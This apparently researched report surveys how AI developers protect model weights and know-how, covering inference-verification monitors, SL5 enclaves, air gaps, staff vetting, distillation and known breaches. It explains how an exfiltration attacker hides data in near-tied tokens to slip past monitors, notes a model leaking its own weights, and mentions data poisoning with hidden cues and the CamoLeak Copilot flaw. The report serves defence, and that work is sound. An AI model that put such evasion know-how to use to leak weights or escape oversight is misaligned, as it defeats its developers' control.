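Checking answers on a second machine takes less compute than generating every answer twice. The second machine already has the finished text, so it can check all the positions in one pass instead of writing them one after another. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that generating text uses the hardware three to five times less efficiently than checking it this way, even for short texts. The security drawback is an extra copy of the weights, on a machine that the same attacker must not be able to compromise. The developer can keep that machine almost entirely disconnected, since customers aren't waiting for it.

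Uncompromised machines can also produce different outputs from the same input, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen. In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, it affected about 2 per cent of tokens. A patient attacker can avoid detection by altering only tokens that were nearly tied.

Rinberg and colleagues tried to calculate the most data that any attacker could hide. They generated answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts, using four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. For the largest, they concluded that their detector would leave an attacker less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic to use. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The calculation is more convincing because it deliberately favours the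 attacker. However, a thief who compressed the model tenfold would still need only about 20 days. The paper is also inconsistent about false alarms, giving the rate as below 1 in 100 in one place and as 1 in 10,000 in another.

Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 tokens, 250 honest answers of 500 tokens each would set off about 12 alarms. Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token the detector classes as dangerous. This rule raised false alarms in at least 98 per cent of the honest streams of 250 answers and missed every attack by someone who did not know the seed. The detector classes a token as dangerous only if it is a mismatch and outside the model's eight most likely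 choices. It missed the attacks because they used only likely tokens, and it raised false alarms because rounding differences in honest answers occasionally produced an unlikely one.

The follow-up deserves some weight because Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored both papers, so it is hardly a hostile test. Its main contribution is a better way to add up weak evidence:

1. The monitor learns from traffic known to be honest how often an answer contains a mismatch, and how close the two competing tokens usually were.
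2. It starts with a score of 1. An answer with a suspicious mismatch can raise the score, and an answer without one can lower it.
3. It sounds the alarm when the score reaches 200.

With these settings, the chance that honest traffic sets off the alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. Half of that 1 per cent covers chance variation during monitoring, and the other half covers errors in the first step. The guarantee holds only while honest traffic resembles the traffic used to calibrate the monitor. If customers start asking different kinds of questions, or engineers update the server software, the developer may have to calibrate it again.

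Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 simulated streams for each model and attack. No honest stream set off an alarm. The results against attacks depended on whether the attacker knew the seed, because an attacker who knows it can confine changes to near-ties.

| Model | Attacker without the seed: share caught, median answers needed | Attacker with the seed, at the highest rate tested: share caught within 250 answers |
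|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100%, 6 | 100% at 0.036 bits per token |
| Qwen3-32B | 100%, 9 | 100% at 0.047 bits per token |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100%, 10 | 1.7% at 0.046 bits per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100%, 14 | 0% at 0.030 bits per token |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. Outputs from honest machines differed three to four times as often for these models, which made the attacker harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that small rounding differences change which parts a token passes through, but four models are too few to establish this.

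Suppose again that a service sends out 1 TB of text a day, and that a token takes up four bytes. At 0.03 bits per token, the day's 250 billion tokens could carry a little under 1 GB of hidden data. Leaking a 1 TB model would take almost three years, and leaking a copy compressed tenfold would take about three and a half months. These times assume that the attacker controls every server and stays hidden throughout, although the experiment covered only 250 answers at a time. The monitor therefore looks useful for protecting whole models, even where it failed to detect the attack. It offers much less protection for small secrets, because a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or around 20 answers, at the same rate.

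Inference verification has begun to move from research into production. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company also began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic so that receiving systems can detect changes made in transit. The signatures have caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch", which suggests that the signing works. Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rates for the prototype, so outsiders cannot compare it with the published methods.

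The same check also helps detect sabotage, since a server that secretly runs an altered model will produce the wrong tokens. Rinberg and colleagues note that the check would not help if the model leaked its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the answers would then match the model perfectly.

### Enclaves and chip security

A developer protecting its weights against the strongest states has to assume that some attackers will control its ordinary servers, its network equipment or one of its employees. Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al., March 2026) is an attempt to set out what protection would require under that assumption. The draft concentrates on what a company must arrange years ahead, such as buildings and chips. The SL5 task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

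The design places weight enclaves inside an outer company network, which can link several sites but has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility and contain as little software as possible. Because only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, the draft bans interactive programming there, which means a researcher cannot type a command, look at the result and try another. The draft allows quick experiments in the outer network, including ones that AI models write and run themselves, as long as they run in confined environments away from the weights.

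A hardware egress limit sits between the two parts. An attacker who takes over a server could remove a software limit, but a physical device that can pass only so many bits per second keeps working even if nobody has noticed the attack. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. They have not yet decided what the limit should be, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

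Inside the enclave, weights are still exposed while the model runs, because even weights stored in encrypted form must be decrypted before the chips can use them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting the weights only inside the accelerator, the specialised chip that does the calculations. An administrator with full control of the host, the ordinary computer that controls the accelerator, therefore cannot read the weights from the chip's memory. An engineer investigating a crash cannot read them either, which makes faults harder to trace.

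The draft requires several features for this:

- a secret identity built into each chip during manufacture, with which it can prove what it is and what software it runs before it receives any weights
- memory that the accelerator itself can close to the host
- encryption of the data that passes between accelerators
- protection against someone who opens or tampers with the chip
- a check that all code carries an approved signature

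Commercial chips do not yet provide all of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so they are not independent of the host. Chip makers' security promises also exclude physical attacks. They therefore do not cover attacks by a state that can get someone into a data centre, which is exactly the kind of attacker SL5 is meant to stop.

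Signatures also don't stop a compromised host from running approved operations in an order that leaks data, even though each one is harmless by itself. The chip could check the order of operations as well, as researchers demonstrated in 2024 in a design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, a developer could combine operations into larger blocks and verify that no sequence of these blocks can leak anything. This wouldn't require waiting for chip makers, but the developer's engineers would have more work whenever they wanted to run something new. Nobody yet knows whether either remedy is practical for training or interpretability research.

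A developer cannot close these gaps at short notice, even by spending more money. New security features take years to design into a chip, so the developer has to persuade the manufacturer to include them long before it needs them.

### Air gaps and secure buildings

An air gap, which completely separates a network from the outside, stops the remote attacks that make up most everyday hacking. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to the whole company network around the enclaves. Outside data first goes to a separate staging area, where automated systems look for hidden attacks and people review whatever is flagged. Researchers can no longer look something up online at their desks, and new software or data reaches them only after screening. The screening is also unreliable because, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in their draft, nobody has a dependable method for spotting training data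 that a skilled attacker has doctored. An air gap therefore protects the weights from theft much better than it protects the model from tampering.

An air gap depends on the physical security of the building, so the draft borrows from the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, and windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. Shielding keeps in stray radio signals that an eavesdropper might use to reconstruct data. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, two cleared employees must be present at all times, and anyone without clearance needs an escort. The rules ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and therefore video calls. They apply wherever someone uses the network, so a company with researchers in San Francisco and a data centre in another state needs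 secure rooms in both places.

Government agencies normally inspect and approve such rooms. Under the draft, the developer's own security chief would certify them instead. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how much assurance that would provide, and they are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

The air gap also rules out the developer's main business, because a network without outside connections cannot serve customers over the internet. The draft accepts this because its main intended user is a company close to automating AI research, which may gain more from using its best model as a researcher than from selling access to it. A company that still depends on selling access to its best model would have to sell a weaker one or protect the commercial copy to a lower standard. Lowering the standard would largely defeat the purpose, since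 a thief would target the commercial copy.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower solution, SL5 facilities that only run finished models. They would use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and mathematical verification of the most critical components. RAND believes that developers could build them today with proven technology. This sounds more optimistic than the SL5 Standard because the task is easier, since a facility with fixed software does not have to cope with researchers who change their code every day. RAND accepts that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make such centres unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

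### Training across several sites

The hardest open question in the SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) is how to train a model across several data centres. A single training run may use chips at multiple sites, and these chips have to exchange weight updates regularly so that they all continue to train the same model. The standard does not allow direct network connections between enclaves, and anything too large for the egress limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

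An egress limit low enough to hinder theft of the weights also hinders training across several sites, because the corrections that the sites exchange are about as large as the model. If both are 1 TB, for illustration, a single exchange at 1 Mbit/s would take 93 days. A courier who delivered one 1 TB drive a day would match a 93 Mbit/s line, but the sites could then synchronise only once a day. The draft mentions daily deliveries as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It says that training across several sites may otherwise be infeasible, or require very different methods from today's.

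Between sites in the outer network, the draft requires at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether even several such devices would protect a long-distance link that carries weights against the strongest states, and they ask for evidence either way. They may relax the rule if such a link can be secured. Otherwise, a developer that wants SL5 has to fit its largest training runs into one facility or find methods that need far less communication.

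Developers cannot easily wait for the answer, because they choose sites and order equipment years in advance. The SL5 Task Force warns in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the present path, AI research will probably be automated before anyone reaches SL5. A company that spreads its next training cluster over three sites may be unable to bring it up to SL5 without giving up the ability to train its largest models on it.

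## Protecting know-how, outputs and access by staff

Know-how is harder to contain than weights, which a developer can lock inside one building, because researchers take what they know with them when they leave. Someone who wants a training recipe can break into a laptop, photograph a whiteboard or talk to a researcher at a conference. An egress limit that would delay the transfer of a terabyte of weights for months would let a recipe written in a few kilobytes of text through in seconds.

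Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how hard an insight is to guard: its size, the number of staff who need it, the places where it exists, and how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. Some training tricks leave no visible trace, but the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, is easy to spot. The most valuable insights are not always the easiest to defend. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was simple enough to give away in a casual conversation.

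### What RAND's experts thought

RAND consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and interviewed eight experts in more depth. The participants judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well five sets of defences would work. RAND then compared the two sets of answers to find defences that were too weak or stricter than necessary. Four participants were security engineers and four were security leaders, but only one specialised in AI research. The study is therefore a better guide to how spies and hackers work than to how much the defences would hinder researchers. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix contains none, so outsiders cannot check individual ratings.

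Of the 44 attack routes, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six new ones are:

- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting a camera or microphone inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- learning secrets from former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation
- doctoring training data so that a model later leaks secrets on a hidden cue

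The experts rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including an amateur with $1,000. Such an attacker might trick staff, find exposed passwords or exploit former employees. These routes depend more on carelessness than on disloyalty, and in RAND's 2024 scores amateurs had little chance with bribes or planted job candidates. A company can therefore stop many attacks on its know-how with training and careful administration, but it needs much more to stop a patient intelligence service.

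AI tools can also give people access that the company's rules deny them. A coding assistant with access to all the company's code may suggest lines from a project that the user is not allowed to open. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, called CamoLeak, that let attackers extract code and passwords from private projects. A developer that gives its research agents broad access to speed up their work must either accept this risk or limit each agent's access as it would a person's.

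### Five levels for know-how

The insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) match the five classes of attacker. Each builds on the equivalent level of protection for weights, so a company cannot reach ISL3 while protecting its weights only at SL2.

| Level | Main additions | What changes in daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intrusions on important devices and networks | Very little |
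| ISL2 | Encrypted devices, security training, exit procedures, sharing on a need-to-know basis | Staff have to ask for another team's sensitive work |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour | No personal devices or USB drives for AI research; limits on copying and screenshots |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access, shielded rooms | Approval for foreign travel, reporting of relationships that could create conflicts, review of publications, searches on leaving |
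| ISL5 | Isolated buildings, cleared staff, separate suppliers for different compartments | No remote work on insights, tighter travel limits, possibly living on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to impose little burden. They compare ISL3 with what security-conscious defence contractors already do, and think ISL4 and ISL5 would change how the whole organisation works and might need government help.

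The experts disagreed most about the expensive measures. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded rooms and soundproofing essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were worth the money. Neither side generally denied the threat or the cost. They disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the measures, which RAND leaves each company to judge. If competitors are likely to discover a technique independently within weeks, moving its inventors into a shielded building makes little sense.

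### Compartmentalising a training method

Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets so that each person knows only the part they need. Suppose 200 researchers know all of a method that cuts the computing power needed to train a model by a third. If each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). With 20 people, it falls to about 10 per cent. The figures are invented to illustrate why the number of people matters even when each of them is quite reliable.

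The developer could divide the method as follows:

1. It finds every copy in code, documents, chat channels, slides and laptops. It moves the ones it needs to a controlled store and deletes the rest.
2. It splits the method according to what people do. Here, 90 researchers need only the mixture of training data, 60 need only the training settings, and 30 need to run the finished program without reading it. The remaining 20 need the whole method, including the experiments that explain why it works.
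3. It gives each part a codename that reveals nothing, a list of authorised people and its own non-disclosure agreement. The login system enforces the list.
4. It sets up a way for people to ask questions across the boundaries, and records what passes between them.
5. When someone leaves or changes teams, it removes their access and reminds them what they must keep secret.

Researchers will notice the fourth step most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with Dr Chen, a fictional data researcher who wants to know how a training recipe's efficiency depends on the data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL3, someone with access to the recipe writes her a summary that answers the question without revealing the techniques. At ISL4, two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique mark that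 would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5, she does not know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her request, a security officer checks the answer, and two people deliver it on removable media.

The other 180 researchers would still know the original method, so dividing it now mainly reduces the number of copies a hacker could find. The benefit is larger for the next improvement, which only 20 people would ever know in full. A company therefore gains most by creating compartments before it makes an important discovery.

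The division slows work down. If each of the 90 data researchers asks one question a week and each summary takes an hour to write, the people who understand the method best spend 90 hours a week writing answers, which is more than two full-time jobs. The researchers who asked also have to wait for an answer, and may guess instead.

Compartments also make errors harder to find. Suppose a new batch of training data contains many duplicates that do harm only in combination with a particular training setting. Neither the data team nor the settings team sees anything wrong with its own work, and only someone who sees both is likely to find the cause. At ISL5, staff who work in one of the most sensitive compartments may not work in any other. RAND calls this particularly challenging in AI research because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. A company could ask a small group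 with full access to look for such faults, but those people would be the most attractive targets for a spy.

Hiring also becomes harder because the company cannot tell candidates much about the work, and researchers who build their reputations through publications may prefer an employer with fewer restrictions. New staff learn less from colleagues. RAND does not measure any of these effects. A developer could measure the delay by dividing one project first and comparing how long it takes to answer questions and fix faults before and after.

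### The Linwei Ding case

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows that stealing AI know-how can take little skill. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the indictment alleged that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. A 2025 indictment alleged that there were more than 1,000 files, but prosecutors at trial spoke of more than 500.

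Prosecutors said a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer several months after the copying began. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he founded a company in China in 2023, and that one of its documents proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors also said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China, so that he would appear to be in the office.

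A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The usual range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI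 trade-secret theft*.

A disorganised thief kept copying for nearly a year, so a company has good reason to watch for large uploads before guarding against listening devices. ISL3 includes software that blocks or flags such transfers. ISL4 adds checks of building entries against travel records, which might have exposed the borrowed badge.

The courts offer less protection. The sentence came more than three years after the last alleged upload, and no court can erase what a recipient has already learned. Prosecutors had files and account records to show a jury. They would have a much harder time proving a case against a researcher who remembered a training method and used it in the next job, especially if the researcher sincerely regarded it as general expertise.

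### Vetting staff

Compartments limit what one employee can reveal, while vetting is meant to keep untrustworthy people out of the most sensitive jobs. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5). Each level includes the obligations of the levels below it.

| Tier | Checks by the company | New obligations for the employee |
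|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, basic corporate access | Background check, repeated every 18 months; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard non-disclosure agreement; accepts monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | None beyond SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper vetting and closer monitoring | Reports foreign contacts; accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and referees | Gives notice of travel; acknowledges the two-person rule |
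| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | Same interviews, repeated screening every 13 months, intensive monitoring on restricted systems | Follows special rules for custodians; accepts restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the form the US government uses for background investigations. The vetting tiers depend on access to protected models and critical security systems, which suits weights better than know-how, because a researcher who has no access to the weights may still know the company's best training method. A company worried about know-how should also consider which compartments a person belongs to when setting their tier.

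Private vetting has limits that more money cannot remove. A company may use only the sources the law allows, which exclude intelligence files on a candidate's contacts. Thiergart and colleagues do not know how to screen people from other countries to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring the laws of California and Illinois would allow.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that a California employer who commissions an outside background check must disclose its nature and scope in writing, obtain the candidate's written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A candidate who was a spy would learn from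 the report what the investigators knew.

For everyone else, the copy protects against mistakes, such as a report that confuses two people with the same name. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for a few defined jobs. Either would make vetting easier, but a person who lost a job because of a false report might never find out why. A company that relies on secret recommendations should at least let candidates appeal to someone who can see the evidence.

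### Suspicion based on nationality

Excluding foreign nationals, as some companies or officials might prefer, would punish people for where they were born instead of anything they have done. It would also drive away people whom American developers need. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. In another count, 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, and 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers worked at US institutions. If a developer turned these researchers away, they could take their knowledge to a Chinese competitor.

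These figures show how large the loss could be, but not how many people would leave. They also include American citizens who were born or studied abroad, whom a ban on foreign nationals would not affect. The concern is still reasonable, because even exempt researchers may take such a rule as a sign that they are unwelcome.

Just Security recommends screening staff on their conduct instead. It points to US arms-export rules under which some employers screen staff for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties there. The checks would become stricter as access became more sensitive, so most employees would face very little screening. This is fairer than a ban, but it is not neutral in practice, because someone with parents in Shanghai has continuing contact with Chinese nationals for reasons unrelated to espionage. The screening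 would be fair only if a family tie led to a conversation rather than automatic exclusion.

The Ding case also suggests that nationality is a poor test of insider risk. Ding, a Chinese national, became a permanent US resident in 2021, and US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens. A ban based on those rules would not have covered him when the copying began in 2022. Vetting him when Google hired him in 2019 could not have found a job offer that came three years later. Monitoring what employees do with files has a better chance of catching someone like him, and it can apply to all staff.

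### Distillation

A developer that sells access to a model is exposed to distillation even if its employees never leak anything. Someone copying the model sends it a large number of questions, discards the poor answers and trains their own model on the rest. Companies commonly use the same technique on their own models to produce smaller versions that are cheaper to run.

Limits designed to protect weights do not stop this. If the copier collects 10 million answers of 500 tokens each, at four bytes per token, they take up 20 GB. That is less than 0.1 per cent of a month's traffic for the service in the earlier example, which sends out 1 TB of text a day. Inference verification would not help either, because every answer comes from the right weights.

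The copy is usually incomplete. The new model learns from what the answers demonstrate, such as how to find a fault in a program, and may miss abilities that the questions didn't cover. It learns less about subjects the original refuses to discuss. The copier also needs chips, engineers and a capable model to start from. A weak starting model may pick up the style of good answers but still be unable to answer new problems well. Distillation therefore helps a competent rival much more than a small group with no model of its own.

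A more ambitious attack, called model extraction, tries to work out a model's weights from its answers. Researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover embedding matrices, the tables of numbers that link tokens to a model's internal calculations, from OpenAI models. These matrices are only one part of a model, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about how plausible model extraction attacks are. For now, a rival can copy much more of a model's behaviour than of its weights.

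Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Chinese developer DeepSeek to illustrate how better algorithms, including distillation, can partly make up for a lack of chips. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The DeepSeek paper that RAND cites on distillation describes copying abilities from DeepSeek's own reasoning model into smaller ones. The paper is good evidence that distillation works, but not that DeepSeek copied an American model.

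Proving that a rival trained its model on another developer's outputs is difficult. Two models may give similar answers because both learned from the same public text, which now includes a lot of AI-generated text. Account records are better evidence, for example if hundreds of accounts with the same payment details send systematic questions about one skill. But the accuser holds those records, and a business testing its own product at scale may produce a similar pattern. An independent examiner with access to the records could make such an accusation much more convincing.

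A developer can make distillation slower and more expensive by checking customers' identities and limiting how much each may use, although a determined copier can open more accounts or buy access through someone else. It can also hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This reasoning is useful training material because it shows the steps as well as the result. But if it is hidden, honest customers can no longer check those steps, so the developer has to decide how much worse to make its product for them to slow down a competitor.

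## Judging what companies actually do

A developer can choose the right security level, publish a plan to reach it and still leave a copy of the model weights on a forgotten server. Outsiders rarely get to inspect a developer's systems, so they have to rely on several kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | What the company has publicly claimed or promised | Whether the measure works, and where it has exceptions |
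| Audit | That an outsider found a control in place on a certain date | Everything outside the agreed scope |
| Outside rating | How companies compare on what they disclose | Practices they keep private |
| Expert estimate | What a well-informed person believes | How that person arrived at it |
| Breach | That at least one defence failed | How many similar attacks failed or went unnoticed |
| Leak found by researchers | That a secret lay in the open | Whether anyone else found it, and what it gave access to |

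A breach is much harder to dispute than a company statement. But a reader has to check which asset each one concerns, because the breach may involve a sales database when the statement is about the model weights.

### Company statements and audits

A company's statement about its security is more useful if someone could show it to be false. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Google's published description of Gemini 2.5 said that it had "been aligned with RAND SL2". This could mean that Google had installed every SL2 measure or had used RAND's list as a guide. Neither would show that a professional hacker had tried to get in and failed. Anthropic's claim that two people must approve each request for access to model weights is easier to test, because any employee who regularly got access without two approvals would know it was false.

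Modest claims and admissions deserve more trust than boasts. A company trying to impress would be unlikely to claim only SL2, and Anthropic had little to gain by announcing that its controls still had exceptions.

According to thezvi in *AI #192*, Anthropic filed an S-1 in October 2026. A company submits this document before selling shares to the American public. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it, so a specific claim about security carries more weight there than in a blog post. The filing's warnings are less informative because lawyers list every risk they can think of. A sentence about hackers stealing the weights would probably appear however good the defences were.

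Companies also report to governments, but outsiders may never see the reports. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how this works in California, where the largest developers must regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from using their models internally. An earlier version of the law would have required these assessments to be public, but companies opposed this requirement and legislators dropped it. One adviser in the state's emergency office reviews the assessments, and the law sets no minimum standard for what they contain.

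An audit can be better evidence because someone outside the company has looked, but its value depends on what the auditor had to check. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are any good. A company could pass with a plan that covers theft by criminals but not by its own senior engineers, even if any of those engineers could steal the model weights.

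Readers of an audit should check its date, which systems it covered, who set its scope, and whether the auditor attacked the defences or only read documents about them. METR has run simulated attacks on OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and thezvi concluded that there was more work to do. Such tests can reveal documented controls that fail in use. But this one concerned the monitoring of AI agents, so it gives little evidence about whether a foreign intelligence service could access the weights.

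### Ratings that leave out the weights

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the best-known comparison of AI companies, has no score for information security. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It could not assess what the companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it.

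The table gives the overall grades and the grades in the two areas closest to security, safety frameworks and governance. Safety frameworks covers published policies, including plans for containing models. Governance covers company structure and whistleblower protection.

| Company | Overall grade (score; A+ is 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
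| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Five answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew about and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a wide split.

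The institute had to assume that official company reports were truthful. A company can therefore raise its grade by writing a better policy, and one with excellent defences may score badly if it discloses little about them. Anthropic's lead is good evidence that it explains itself better than its competitors, but doesn't show that its weights are harder to steal.

Ratings with "security" in the title can measure how well a model resists misuse rather than how well a company protects its weights. The research organisation FAR.AI ranked four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to get each one to help reliably with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while FAR.AI found no general method that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about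 $14,000. These estimates are useful for judging a model that customers reach over the internet, but a model could top the ranking even if its weights were stored on a badly protected server.

### Where experts put the leading companies

Two people who follow the subject closely have placed the leading companies on RAND's scale.

On 30 May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were "just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3". She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun work on parts of SL4, and that some developers were much further behind. She co-led a task force of about 40 people from across the industry, so she was well placed to hear how companies protect their models. But this was her own estimate, and she did not name the companies at either end or explain which measures she had counted.

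*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, judges the companies' security to be "broadly equivalent" to SL3 and gives some of its basis in a footnote. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes one SL4 measure, a rule that only approved programs may run. It also describes limits on outgoing data, although Anthropic enforces them in the network and SL4 requires hardware enforcement. The essay cites signs that OpenAI might be doing something similar, but found less public detail. The estimate for the whole industry therefore rests largely on documents from Anthropic, the company that discloses the most.

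The two estimates come from different people using different evidence, and Thiergart's range already reached SL3, so they shouldn't be read as a year's progress from SL2 to SL3. A company that still has gaps at SL3 also doesn't reach SL4 by adopting a single SL4 measure. Anthropic's security standard doesn't cover some of the insiders whom SL3 is supposed to stop, so even "broadly SL3" is a generous description of what the company promises.

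Giving a company a single level also hides differences between its models. Developers keep internal versions without the usual refusals, and others deliberately trained to misbehave for research. A company can't know what level it has reached unless it can list these internal models. The essay's main recommendation is that companies make such a list and protect the riskier models more strongly than the public product.

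Together, the estimates make it unlikely that any leading developer has reached SL4 throughout, but they are too vague to show which companies have reached SL3. RAND's list of 262 controls for SL3 would allow a much better answer. A company could have an auditor count how many it has fully in place and publish the total without revealing where the gaps are.

### Known breaches and leaks

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned how its researchers design their models. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, according to AI Frontiers. The intrusion shows that an outsider could reach know-how at a leading developer, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's defences today, since the company has had more than three years to change them.

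Leaks in 2025 resulted more from carelessness than from skilled attacks. In January, security researchers found a way into DeepSeek databases. In July, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US government cost-cutting body, accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. This access lets a stranger use a model, which is less serious than having a copy because the owner can revoke access once someone notices.

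Researchers often find such leaks by searching public code and servers for passwords and access keys left there by mistake. A working key proves that anyone could have used it, but not that anyone did. Counting leaks is a poor way to rank companies, because a company that publishes no code gives researchers nothing to search and appears to have a perfect record.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* draws on earlier reports to describe several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about the company's unannounced Mythos Preview model. Later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched a programme to offer the model to a limited set of users.

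The April incident is the most serious of the three. The Future of Life Institute credits Mythos with finding thousands of previously unknown software flaws and writing working attacks for them, so Anthropic had good reason to control who could use it. The group got around that control without stealing any weights. The weak point was a contractor, so a company could lose control of a restricted model this way even with excellent protection around its own servers.

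The threat at OpenAI seems to have come from an insider. On 30 September 2026, a team that searches for surveillance equipment found a hidden recorder plugged into the back of a conference room television, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The News' *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* dates its installation to about 28 September, so it was probably in place for two days. The FBI arrested an engineer on 9 October, and ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports that he faces federal charges, which a court has yet to test. OpenAI has found no sign that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

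This case counts partly in OpenAI's favour, because the company was looking for microphones and found one quickly. The case also strengthens the argument of the RAND experts who wanted protection against eavesdropping. We cannot tell from one successful search how many devices earlier searches missed.

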